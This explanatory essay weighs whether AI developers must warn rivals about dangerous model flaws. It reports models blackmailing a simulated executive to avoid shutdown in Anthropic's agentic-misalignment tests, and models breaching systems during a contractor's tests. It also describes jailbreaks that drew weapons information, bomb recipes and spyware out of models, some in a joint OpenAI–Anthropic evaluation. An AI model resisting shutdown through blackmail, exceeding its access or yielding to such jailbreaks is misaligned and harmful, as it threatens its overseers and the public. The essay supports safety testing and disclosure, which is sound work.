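# When AI developers have a duty to warn one another about serious safety flaws

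## How one developer comes to know of a flaw in another's model

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and often add filters as a second safeguard. These safeguards sometimes fail. Because AI developers test, buy, host and study one another's models, one of them can learn of a dangerous weakness before the model's builder does. Whether it then has a duty to warn the builder is mainly an ethical question, though contracts and statutes also bear on it.

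In a hypothetical case, a laboratory about to release a new model compares its safeguards with a rival's. Its testers send the rival's public model a hundred questions about weapons that could kill many people, and the model refuses nearly all of them. Then one tester rewords the questions in a particular way, and the model answers ninety of them in detail. She gets the same result the next day, and again from a second account. Nobody at the laboratory knows of anyone who has used the trick to do harm, or whether the rival, the only company that can repair the model, has already found it.

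The laboratory is the finder, the developer that discovers a flaw in a model it did not build. The rival is the affected developer, which built the flawed model and can change it. The people at risk are the users and members of the public whom the flaw could harm. In a case about weapons, most of them will never have used the model. The tester's rewording is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request. A flaw is transferable if several developers' models have it, in which case the finder may well be an affected developer too.

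*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" because the security profession's term, "vulnerability", leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI models, such as bias. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This definition depends on the developer's intentions, so it is awkward to apply when a developer never set out to make its model refuse anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report such problems, avoids this by defining a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy. The policy can be explicit or implicit, so a model can be flawed even if its developer has published no policy.

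A single bad answer is usually not enough. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a spam filter to let some spam through, so a report of one missed message helps nobody, but a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. They allow that some failures are unacceptable even once. Repeatability is why the second day and the second account matter in the invented case.

A flaw also differs from an incident, which is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw can exist for years without causing one. In October 2026 a researcher named Peter Garrigan said he could manipulate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, into giving information on biological weapons and sarin. According to Mediafax's *AI-ul chinezesc care a stârnit îngrijorare*, a Romanian report that relays an American one, Moonshot opened an internal investigation and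 was in direct contact with him, but had not publicly confirmed all his results. His results came from tests, and there was no sign that anyone had used the model to make a weapon, so if he is right, he found a flaw that had not led to an incident. He also said that American models have similar problems, which would make the flaw transferable.

### Routes to discovery

The invented laboratory found the flaw while testing a competitor's product for comparison, which is ordinary practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off its rival OpenAI's access to them in August 2025 but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard in the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. A developer's ability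 to find flaws in a rival's model therefore depends partly on the rival's willingness to allow access.

The closest real counterpart to the invented case came out of such testing. As part of its routine evaluations, Anthropic ran safety tests on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling the result "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". Anthropic later put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning, to a revised version, R1-0528. It refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, according to *Questions for the Record* (2025), the written answers that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

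Those numbers are less one-sided than Amodei's remark suggests. Anthropic's own models answered about half of the questions, so the models differed in degree. Clark also wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks, and a model that refuses far too few requests can still lack the knowledge to help an attacker much.

A developer may also learn of a flaw in another's model by studying its own, since other models may share the weakness. Anthropic found one such behaviour in its Claude models and made it public when it released Claude Opus 4. In a simulated company, that model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, designed so that blackmail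 looked like the only way out. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic knew of no instance of this behaviour in real use.

By studying its own product, Anthropic had found a flaw in its competitors' products. It published the methods for anyone to use. In 2026, a follow-up by other researchers, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios. It found rates of 0–1% in the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while DeepSeek V3.2 still chose blackmail 94% of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether publication prompted the repairs, but it does show that a transferable flaw can disappear from one company's models and remain in another's long after it was made public.

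Developers also encounter each other's models through ordinary business. OpenAI's technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic revoked the access under its terms of service after it learned that OpenAI engineers were using the tool to test GPT-5. A programmer who works with a rival's tool every day may find a flaw without looking for one. A cloud host, which runs other companies' models on its own computers and sells access to them, may hear of a flaw from its customers or security staff, and an investor may learn of one from confidential briefings. Amazon is both a cloud host for Anthropic and an investor in it, and it also trains its own models. Knowledge gained in these ways is often subject to contract terms, some of which may restrict what the finder can tell others.

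### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

Finally, developers can agree in advance to test each other's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI tested those two Claude models and compared the results with those of its own four. Both companies ran their tests through the public API, the interface for outside programmers, rather than through the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because the filters would have interfered with the tests. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place, and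 the tests measured these. A harmful answer in the tests therefore does not prove that an ordinary user could have got the same answer from the finished product.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude-based program played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and a second Claude model scored the replies, in nearly all cases without being told which model had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harm when their standing instructions encouraged it. They helped plan attacks on sporting events, gave recipes for improvised bombs and wrote spyware, usually after a plain request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. The reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests. Every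 model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which in the worst conversations included endorsing what looked like delusions.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, and at protecting hidden text. On factual questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

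The Claude models scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The main test put 60 forbidden questions to each model, each in about 20 disguises, and an automatic grader marked the answers. When OpenAI's researchers read through the apparent failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark nuanced refusals as compliance. Some failures were genuine, particularly where the disguise presented a harmful request as a question about history, but sending Anthropic the raw scores would have overstated the problem. Bowman and colleagues report that their own tests handicapped OpenAI's models, which they ran in software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of conversations.

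The two companies shared their findings with each other after the tests and before the joint publication, "to reduce the chances of major misunderstandings", as Bowman and colleagues put it. By August both had released newer models and claimed progress on misuse. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic had identified generally matched problems it was already working on.

The exercise provides only limited evidence about a duty to warn. It shows that competitors can examine each other's models and share unwelcome results without quarrelling. But the two companies had agreed to cooperate before either knew what it would find, and both expected to publish. The invented laboratory has made no such agreement, and it knows of an undisclosed flaw that its rival has not asked about. Bowman and colleagues also expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing because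 of the difficult logistics, so most discoveries will probably still happen outside them.

### Warning, reporting and publishing

The laboratory in the invented case could do three things with its discovery, which people often call "disclosure" without distinguishing between them. It could privately warn the affected developer, who could then repair the model. It could report the flaw to a government, which usually cannot repair the model but may be able to press the developer to do so or prepare for an attack. Or it could publish the flaw, which would inform the people at risk and potential attackers at the same time.

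Anthropic has disclosed flaws in other companies' models both privately and publicly. Before publishing *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which describes a weakness in its own models and those of other companies, it briefed other AI developers. It was more public about DeepSeek. Amodei discussed the test results on the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025, and Congress received Clark's figures that September. The interview included a message to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek could hear it no sooner than anyone else.

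The warning to developers and the warning to the public can also come from different parties. In late July 2026 Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several laboratories, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests, and that a single issue lay behind all four cases. By then these were incidents as well as flaws. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the companies then disclosed separately, so that the public learned in stages, with Google last. The companies decided when to warn the public.

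Under coordinated disclosure, the custom in software security, the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. This order makes sense only if telling the fixer and telling the public are distinct acts. Telling a government is also a separate act. Even if a laboratory must tell its rival about a flaw, it does not follow that it must tell a ministry, and telling the ministry warns the rival only if an official passes the message on.

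### Kinds of duty

The laboratory's duty to warn its rival may be legal, contractual or moral. A legal duty comes from a statute, a regulation or a court's ruling, and the state can enforce it. A contractual duty comes from an agreement, and the other party can enforce it. For example, a cloud host may have promised to report security problems in the models it hosts. The laboratory may also have a moral duty, and do wrong by keeping quiet, even if no law or contract requires it to speak. A confidentiality clause may even forbid a warning that the laboratory morally ought to give.

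Public commitments don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* says that model developers need a process for disclosing significant risks, and any remedies, to each other, and commits the company to experimenting with one. This statement is voluntary and isn't law, but it may have moral weight if others come to rely on it. The same may be true of the information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

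Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable, but nobody is wronged if a person chooses not to. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning beyond what duty requires. Warning a competitor about a flaw could also be supererogatory, in which case the developer that found the flaw would deserve praise for giving the warning but would be free to withhold it. If warning is a duty, then staying silent wrongs the people whom the silence exposes to harm.

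A duty need not be absolute, however. A pro tanto duty (Latin for "to that extent") holds unless a weightier consideration defeats it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should stop to help if she comes across a road accident on the way, but she still owes the friend a call and an apology because the promise counted for something. Similarly, a laboratory with good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak might still owe its rival notice that one exists. The laboratory could skip a warning that was only a kindness because its testers were busy that week, but to set aside a pro tanto duty it would need a reason that outweighs the harm its silence could allow.

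## The argument from the duty of rescue

The most direct reason for the laboratory to warn its rival is that people may die if it doesn't. This reason appeals to what philosophers call the duty of rescue, a moral duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires limited sacrifice. Philosophers disagree about how much sacrifice the duty can require, and the case for warning depends partly on that limit.

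### How much a rescuer must give up

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong to let refugees from East Bengal go hungry. The strong version of his principle is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The weak version applies only to very bad things, and it excuses anyone who would have to sacrifice something "morally significant", even if that mattered far less than the harm. On both versions, a person who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, since muddy clothes hardly matter.

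The two versions lead to different conclusions when the rescuer would have to do something slightly wrong. Suppose the laboratory found the jailbreak while working on a customer's systems, and had promised to keep everything it learned there confidential. Breaking a promise is morally significant, so under the weak version the laboratory would be allowed to stay silent. Under the strong version, it must warn its rival unless keeping the promise matters about as much as the lives at stake. Keeping a lead over the rival matters little under either version, though lost sales could matter somewhat if people lost their jobs as a result.

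T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), limits the duty by the size of the sacrifice. According to his Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if this takes "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Singer's strong version instead compares the sacrifice with the harm, so a rescuer may have to give up more when more lives are at stake. Scanlon also counts what a person has already given up in earlier rescues, so that moderate sacrifices do not add up without limit.

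*Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* combines the two tests, requiring that the burden be small enough for the rescuer to bear reasonably and that the benefit to others be large compared with it. People who reject Singer's conclusions about famine can still accept this combined test, so an argument for a duty to warn can safely use it.

Some philosophers would ask more of rescuers. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, describe a man who can save a child on a railway line by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train, and report that many people think he must. They add that psychiatrists have a duty to warn third parties about a dangerous patient, even though breaking confidentiality may expose them to legal penalties. Barry (2012), in *How Much for the Child?*, argues that a person ordinarily has to make only a moderate sacrifice,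 even for a child dying right in front of her, and that the cases that seem to call for more have special features. Neither side would think an email and a few hours of a tester's time too much to ask of a developer warning a rival, but they would disagree if the warning meant giving away a trade secret or losing a large contract.

### The argument in steps

With the combined test as its moral premise, the argument runs as follows:

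1. A flaw in the affected developer's model threatens people with serious harm.
2. The finder can help prevent that harm by warning the affected developer.
3. The finder can reasonably bear the cost of warning, and that cost is small compared with the harm.
4. Anyone who can help prevent serious harm to others at such a cost ought to do so, unless a weightier consideration stands in the way.
5. Therefore the finder ought to warn the affected developer, unless a weightier consideration stands in the way.

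The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. In practice, people will argue mostly about the facts in the first three. The invented laboratory's jailbreak would be less dangerous than it looks if the model's answers contained only what is already in a chemistry textbook. Clark's account of DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a model can have a real flaw that poses little threat to anyone.

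The word "help" in the second premise also needs some defence. The passer-by at the pond pulls the child out herself, but the laboratory cannot repair its rival's model. Its warning protects no one until the rival's engineers read it, believe it and find a repair. Still, a passer-by who cannot swim ought to shout for a lifeguard, and we would blame her if she didn't. Friedland noted in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist* (2015) that Quebec's charter of rights lets a person meet the duty to aid someone in peril by calling for help.

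Jeremy Bentham describes a man about to carry a lighted candle into a room scattered with gunpowder, and a bystander who knows about the powder but lets him go in. This example is closer to the laboratory's position than the pond is, because nothing has exploded yet and the bystander needs only to speak. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, a paper otherwise sceptical about the uses of the rescue principle, counts Bentham's example among the widely accepted cases of a clear duty.

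### The people to whom the finder owes the warning

A developer that finds a flaw owes the warning to the people at risk, even though it sends the warning to the affected developer. Someone who shouts to a lifeguard about a drowning child does it for the child. Likewise, a laboratory warns its rival because the rival can make other people safer, and any benefit to the rival's reputation is a side effect.

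The laboratory owes this duty to the people at risk, so the rival's own behaviour does not cancel it. The rival may have poached the laboratory's staff or once kept quiet about a flaw in the laboratory's model, but the people at risk did neither and would suffer just as much from an attack. Any further duty to the rival itself, based on cooperation or promises between the two companies, needs a separate argument.

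Some developers may not want to hear about flaws in their systems. Knowing about a flaw can delay a launch, and a company that knows and does nothing can look worse in court. A developer might publish no address for reports, or answer them with a letter from its lawyers. But a laboratory that finds a flaw in a rival's system owes the warning to the people at risk, so the rival cannot waive it the way a patient can decline to hear a test result. The laboratory should therefore make a real effort to get the message through, perhaps by writing to an engineer it knows there.

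If the rival still refuses to listen, another warning will not help anyone, so the argument no longer supports giving one. The danger remains, however, so the laboratory has to consider other ways to help, such as telling a company that hosts the model, a government or the public, and weigh the drawbacks of each. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that a duty to assist depends on the drawbacks for the people receiving help and for ideals, as well as for the helper. Publishing a working jailbreak, for example, could leave the people at risk worse off than silence would.

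Sometimes the affected developer is itself a possible victim, for example if a flaw would let an outsider steal its model's parameters. The developer can decline protection for its own property, but not on behalf of anyone a thief might harm with the stolen model.

### Where the pond and the jailbreak differ

Singer's passer-by can see the child, but the tester who finds a jailbreak cannot point to anyone it will hurt, and people tend to care less about victims they cannot picture. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy in Oregon, died of leukaemia after the state's public insurance programme refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. The case drew wide television coverage and public outrage, although the legislature eventually chose to extend health care to many people rather than pay for expensive procedures for a few. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts that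 the ethicist Albert Jonsen had named the impulse to save an identifiable person the "rule of rescue" a year earlier, after noticing that health officials were comfortable judging most treatments by their efficiency, but not those that save lives.

Rulli and Millum accept that people have this impulse but deny that it is a sound moral principle. They consider several meanings of "identifiable". It can't mean that the rescuer knows who the victim is, because one must save a drowning stranger. It might mean that the victim is close by, or that the rescuer can single her out. But then the duty would extend to the malnourished street children whom people in Calcutta pass every day, and those who want a narrow duty of rescue usually regard helping them as charity. Rulli and Millum conclude that the only remaining difference is that some people's needs catch our attention more than others', which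 is a psychological fact and no reason to favour anyone. Singer had already argued similarly about distance, saying that a child ten yards away has no stronger claim than a Bengali whose name he will never learn.

The lack of names therefore doesn't excuse the laboratory. The spreading of risk is a harder problem. Suppose the jailbreak gives each of a hundred million people a one in a hundred million chance of being killed. On average one of them will die, but nobody is in a dire plight today, and each person has only a weak complaint if the laboratory says nothing. This matters on a theory like Scanlon's, in which the test is what each individual could reasonably object to. Philosophers who share his approach disagree about whether to weigh people's complaints before anyone knows how a risk will turn out or afterwards, when the victims of any attack will have suffered the whole harm. The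 dispute may not change the answer when a warning takes so little effort, since the laboratory's complaint about having to write an email is weak too.

The harm from a jailbreak is also uncertain, whereas the child is already drowning. Rulli and Millum describe rescuing people as averting "threats of near-certain, serious harm", and an unreported jailbreak seldom poses one. Attackers may never discover it, or may lack the materials and skill to use the model's output. On a strict reading, then, warning the rival is more like reporting a broken fence beside a pond than pulling a child out of the water. We would blame someone less for ignoring the fence than for ignoring the child, but a person who notices the fence, knows that children play nearby and has the owner's telephone number still ought to call.

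*Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* accounts for uncertainty by stating the duty of easy rescue in terms of the resulting or expected benefit, so a harm counts for less when it is less likely. On this version, a modest chance of many deaths can oblige a laboratory to write to its rival, even if it would not oblige the laboratory to spend a year's revenue. The duty needs some lower limit on probability, because otherwise the laboratory would have to write to its rival about every odd answer a model gives.

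Another difference is that someone else created the danger. The rival built and sells the model, and should have tested it properly. If terrorists use the jailbreak, they and perhaps the rival will deserve more blame than the laboratory. But a man who sees a stranger push a child into a pond still has to pull the child out, though he may fairly bill the stranger for his ruined suit. Likewise, the rival's fault affects who should pay, but it doesn't protect the people at risk while the rival is unaware of the flaw. A warning alerts the company that ought to fix it.

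The rival's responsibility limits what the laboratory has to provide. The laboratory may owe a description clear enough for the rival's engineers to reproduce the flaw, but not weeks of free repair work. Rulli and Millum point out that rescue cases are more common where institutions do their jobs badly. They cite India, where childhood vaccination varies widely within and between states, suggesting that some children go without because their state institutions are failing them. Similarly, when a developer releases badly tested models, its competitors keep finding problems it should have found. The competitors then have good reason to press the developer to test better, as well as to report what they find.

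This leads to the objection that the demand never ends. Singer's passer-by meets one drowning child, but a laboratory that tests its rivals' models every week may find something dangerous every week. Rulli and Millum call this the problem of the duty's scope. They imagine researchers in sub-Saharan Africa who are studying some other condition when a participant develops cerebral malaria. Drugs are cheap and the need is urgent, so the researchers seem obliged to treat her. But they could treat many people in the surrounding population just as cheaply, and a researcher who never left home could send money for needy children elsewhere. Singer accepts that, in the world as it is, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. Most people find this too demanding and look for a principled limit.

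Rulli and Millum look to people's roles to decide who owes rescue to whom. A government's health service owes rescue first to its own population. Lifeguards have a special duty to swimmers, but only the same duty as anyone else to people trapped in burning buildings. Roles only partly settle what AI developers owe. A developer has a role towards its own customers but not towards its rival's, and no established profession of AI testing has settled what its members owe the public. Rulli and Millum say that even the role of the medical researcher remains contested. A developer that finds a flaw in a rival's system probably has only the general duty of rescue that everyone has.

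The general duty is enough to require a warning that takes little effort, though, and the demands of warning do not accumulate as those of donating do. There is always another child who needs medicine, so a duty to give money can use up everything a person has. A laboratory can report only the flaws it knows about, few of which will be serious enough to report, and it can make each report easier by using a standard form and a regular contact. Scanlon's allowance for earlier sacrifices becomes relevant for a small organisation whose staff have already spent months on other companies' flaws. It could fairly say that another long investigation would be too great a burden, though passing on what it already knows would rarely be.

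### Unsought findings in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for years about a problem much like the laboratory's. For example, a volunteer in a memory study has a brain scan that shows a possible tumour. The researcher is not her doctor and was not looking for tumours, but he now knows something that could save her life. Such discoveries are called incidental findings. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* describes a survey of 796 members of American research ethics committees, in which the most common reason for telling participants about incidental genetic findings was something close to the duty of easy rescue.

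Beskow and Burke (2010) applied the duty of rescue to genetic studies in *Offering Individual Genetic Research Results*. They argued that it covers a result that indicates a high probability of a serious condition for which an effective intervention is available. It doesn't cover a gene variant that slightly raises the risk of a disease, or a strong sign of a disease that nobody can treat. These conditions are easy to apply to AI. The flaw would have to make serious harm likely enough to matter, and somebody would have to be able to repair the model or otherwise reduce the danger.

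Other proposals make some disclosures optional. *A Just Standard* describes a scheme by Susan Wolf and colleagues that sorts findings by how much good they are likely to do the participant. Researchers should disclose a finding such as a brain tumour, where the benefit clearly exceeds the burden. They may disclose a serious but untreatable condition that the participant would probably want to know about. They should not disclose findings of little or unclear medical importance, such as cysts, which would probably cause more worry than benefit. A developer deciding what to send a rival could use a similar scheme, because the rival's engineers may overlook a report about weapons if they also receive every bad answer the developer's testers collect.

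Research findings are often unreliable, which is the main reason to doubt that rescue is a good model for reporting them. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies: Never Easy, Rarely Rescue* argues that the duty of easy rescue does not help researchers who scan whole populations. A research scan may not show whether a disease is present, and even an accurate result may not lead to better treatment. AI testers have the same difficulty, as OpenAI found with its automatic grader in the 2025 exercise. A finder should therefore check its result before it claims to be rescuing anyone. But a false alarm does less damage in AI testing. In medical research it may send a healthy volunteer for frightening and risky procedures, while an AI company would lose some of its engineers' time. So a finder can reasonably warn a company on weaker evidence than a researcher would need to alarm a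 volunteer.

In other cases the finding is accurate but treatment is hard to provide. Rulli and Millum discuss researchers studying malaria in Mali who discover that a participant has a severe heart defect. No hospital in the country can treat it, so saving her would mean flying her abroad for an expensive operation. Telling her takes little effort but does not save her. The laboratory is usually better placed than these researchers, because the company it tells already has the engineers and the access to fix the flaw. Telling the company, which also takes little effort, is then most of what the laboratory has to contribute.

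The medical analogy is weaker in one respect, because researchers may owe a participant something in return for her time and medical data. The people at risk from the rival's model have given the laboratory nothing and have probably never heard of it. Insofar as the medical duty depends on the researchers' relationship with the participant, it does not support a duty to warn strangers. The argument from rescue does not need such a relationship, but without one it rests only on the general duty to rescue.

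A duty to report dangerous flaws raises the question of whether there is also a duty to look for them. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that in genetics the duty to disclose does imply a duty to search in some cases, because searching can also bring large expected benefits with a bearable burden. Suppose a laboratory has a finished set of test questions and could run it on a rival's model in an afternoon. It would be odd if the laboratory had a strict duty to report a flaw it had found by accident but no reason to spend that afternoon. However, most searches take more effort, and each has only a small chance of finding something the rival does not know. The rival also has the main responsibility for searching its own model. But a laboratory clearly should not leave its own test results unread to avoid having to report what they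 show.

### Whether a company can owe a rescue

Singer's passer-by acts for herself and ruins her own clothes, whereas a laboratory's managers act for a company and work with other people's money. The fullest discussion of whether companies have duties of rescue concerns the drug companies that held AIDS medicines while millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa were dying. In *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, Dunfee (2006) argued that a company with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to doing so. He set the minimum at the largest of four sums: what the company spent on social projects in its most recent year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national average. He allowed a company in financial distress to spend less.

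A finder can resemble Dunfee's drug companies, since it may be the only organisation other than the attackers that knows of the flaw. His formula fits less well, because a laboratory that had met its annual target for social spending could hardly use that to justify keeping quiet about a weapons jailbreak. de los Reyes (2022), in *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, thinks the formula's statute-like detail makes Dunfee's argument less plausible even for the cases he had in mind. One can drop the arithmetic and keep the idea that a rare ability to help creates a stronger duty.

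The best-known objection comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1970 that managers should serve the shareholders. He assumed that shareholders generally want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". A manager who helps a competitor fix its product seems to do the opposite. In a discussion with the ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh, reported in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, one participant said that firms "are not passers-by" and that only their owners have such obligations. Another asked why individuals shouldn't buy the medicines and give them away. The group also considered a cab driver who sees someone in need but does not own the cab.

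These objections are stronger against donations than against warnings. A shareholder who wants to help AIDS patients can give away her dividends. But she can't warn anyone about a jailbreak, because she doesn't know it exists, and if the company told all its shareholders, attackers might find out too. If the managers stay silent, nobody fulfills whatever duty the owners have.

The business ethicist Santiago Mejia has developed a reply along these lines, which de los Reyes summarises. Mejia accepts Friedman's view that managers are the shareholders' agents, but argues that shareholders have moral duties of their own. If they would have to coordinate to fulfil a duty that arises from the company's activities, the manager should fulfil it for them. For example, the cab's owner would be wrong to drive past a dying man to save a few minutes, so he can't rightly instruct his driver to do it. Friedman's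 exception for ethical custom may also permit warnings, but only where developers already have a custom of giving them.

The argument works even if a company is not a moral person. Friedland, who defends a corporate duty to assist, holds that the duty applies well enough to the executives who run the company. The duty is stronger the more uniquely the organisation is placed to help without undue risk to itself. In the laboratory, the tester knows about the flaw and her superiors can authorise a message to the rival. She fulfils most of her duty by telling them promptly and accurately. If they decide to do nothing, she could still warn the rival herself, but she might lose her job, and many versions of the rescue principle would not require so large a sacrifice.

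Hsieh thought rescue was compatible with running a business for profit because managers can take claims in order of priority, meeting the urgent one and then returning to their ordinary work. The company does not have to change its purpose. A warning fits this account well because the laboratory has done most of what the duty of rescue requires once the rival has confirmed the flaw and has what it needs to reproduce it.

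The rescue argument applies to managers whatever their company makes and whether or not they care about other people's well-being, because a person's duty to save a drowning child does not depend on her employer's business or her kindness. Some writers would instead make the duty depend on the kind of company. *Intrinsic values and human rights* argues that a drug company has a special duty to honour the right to health care, even at the expense of its long-run profits, because health care defines its industry. By similar reasoning, a laboratory founded to make AI safe might owe more than one founded to sell advertising. De los Reyes addresses managers who already care about other people's well-being and explains when that commitment should move them to act, so his account is hard to apply to managers who don't care.

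### The conditions of the duty

The rescue argument therefore supports a pro tanto duty to warn the affected developer, owed by the finder to the people at risk. The duty depends on five conditions:

- **Severity.** The flaw could lead to serious harm, such as deaths or grave injuries. Embarrassing or useless answers are not enough.
- **Certainty.** The finder has checked that the flaw is real, and harm is likely enough to justify the cost of a warning.
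- **Usefulness.** The affected developer can do something about the danger, and does not already know all that the finder could tell it.
- **Cost.** The finder can reasonably bear the cost, and that cost is small compared with the harm it could help prevent.
- **Other warners.** Nobody better placed has given the warning or can be relied on to give it. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development by sharing electronic health records?* makes it a condition of rescue that no one else is more capable of helping, although Singer denies that idle bystanders reduce anyone's duty.

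If any of these conditions fails, the finder has no duty of rescue to warn the affected developer. It might still owe a warning for another reason, for instance because it promised one or because its own work helped create the danger.

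## Duties from reliance, fair cooperation and contribution to the danger

A laboratory may owe its rival a warning that a bystander would not, because it promised one, accepted the rival's warnings for years without giving any in return, or built the component that failed. A promise or a history of accepting warnings can oblige it to report a flaw too minor for the duty of rescue. Having built the component can oblige it to bear burdens that the duty of rescue would not impose.

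### Scanlon's principles about expectations

Suppose the laboratory has told its rival that it will pass on any serious flaw it finds in the rival's models, so the rival moves some of its testers to other work. Then the laboratory finds the weapons jailbreak and keeps quiet. Its silence is worse than an indifferent stranger's, because the rival would have had more people looking for the jailbreak if the laboratory had never given that assurance.

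Scanlon explains this kind of wrong in *What We Owe to Each Other*. He treats promises as one case of a wider class of duties about the expectations we create in others, and sets out several principles for that class.

T. M. Scanlon's principle of due care requires people to take care not to create reasonable but false expectations about what they will do when they have good reason to think others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. A laboratory that announces a warning programme without the staff to run it breaks this principle as soon as it makes the announcement, even if it never finds a flaw.

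Under the principle of loss prevention, someone who has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect an action, and who has good reason to believe that person will suffer significant loss without it, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. One way is to do what the other person expects. Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) point out that one can also correct the expectation or compensate the other person for the loss.

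Scanlon's principle of fidelity, Principle F, requires a party to actually do what it has led another to expect, unless the other consents to a change or there is some special justification. It applies when the first party intentionally creates the expectation, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, acts in order to give that assurance and has good reason to think it has succeeded. Each party must also know that the other understands all this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second party need not suffer any loss except that its belief turns out to be false. Under this principle, the laboratory could not excuse its silence by showing that the rival had carried on testing as before.

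Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, illustrates why assurance matters with a mother who asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother on a trip abroad. She wants some peace of mind, but above all she wants the younger boy to be safe. Likewise, a developer that asks a competitor to promise to warn it about flaws wants to receive the warnings, and would gain little from just feeling confident that they will come.

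If the laboratory has already found a dangerous flaw, reporting it is usually the only reasonable way to prevent the loss. The laboratory could instead write to the rival and say that it no longer shares its findings, but the rival would need time to rebuild a testing team, and the letter would do nothing to close a jailbreak the laboratory had already found. Compensation would be no use to anyone the jailbreak had helped to kill.

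### How a practice of warning leads others to test less

The harm builds up gradually. Suppose the rival's models contain ten serious flaws a year and its own testers find eight. The laboratory announces that it will report whatever it finds, and does so for a year. The rival notices that some of its work duplicates the laboratory's and reassigns a few testers. The remaining testers find only six flaws, but the laboratory reports two of the other four, so the rival still repairs eight and spends less on testing.

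Then the laboratory stops reporting without telling anyone. The rival assumes the laboratory has found no flaws, because it said it would report any it found. Four flaws a year now stay in the models, up from two before the announcement, so the people at risk are worse off than if the laboratory had never offered to help.

The laboratory owes a warning on this ground only if it knowingly created the expectation, the rival reasonably depended on it, and someone stands to lose if the expectation isn't met. A chance remark by one of the laboratory's engineers at a conference wouldn't meet the first requirement. A rival that dismissed all its testers after reading a press release wouldn't meet the second, because it is unreasonable to make a competitor one's only safeguard. If the rival changed nothing in response to the expectation, only fidelity could still support a duty, and fidelity requires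 something close to a promise. Tort law has related rules for people who undertake to protect others.

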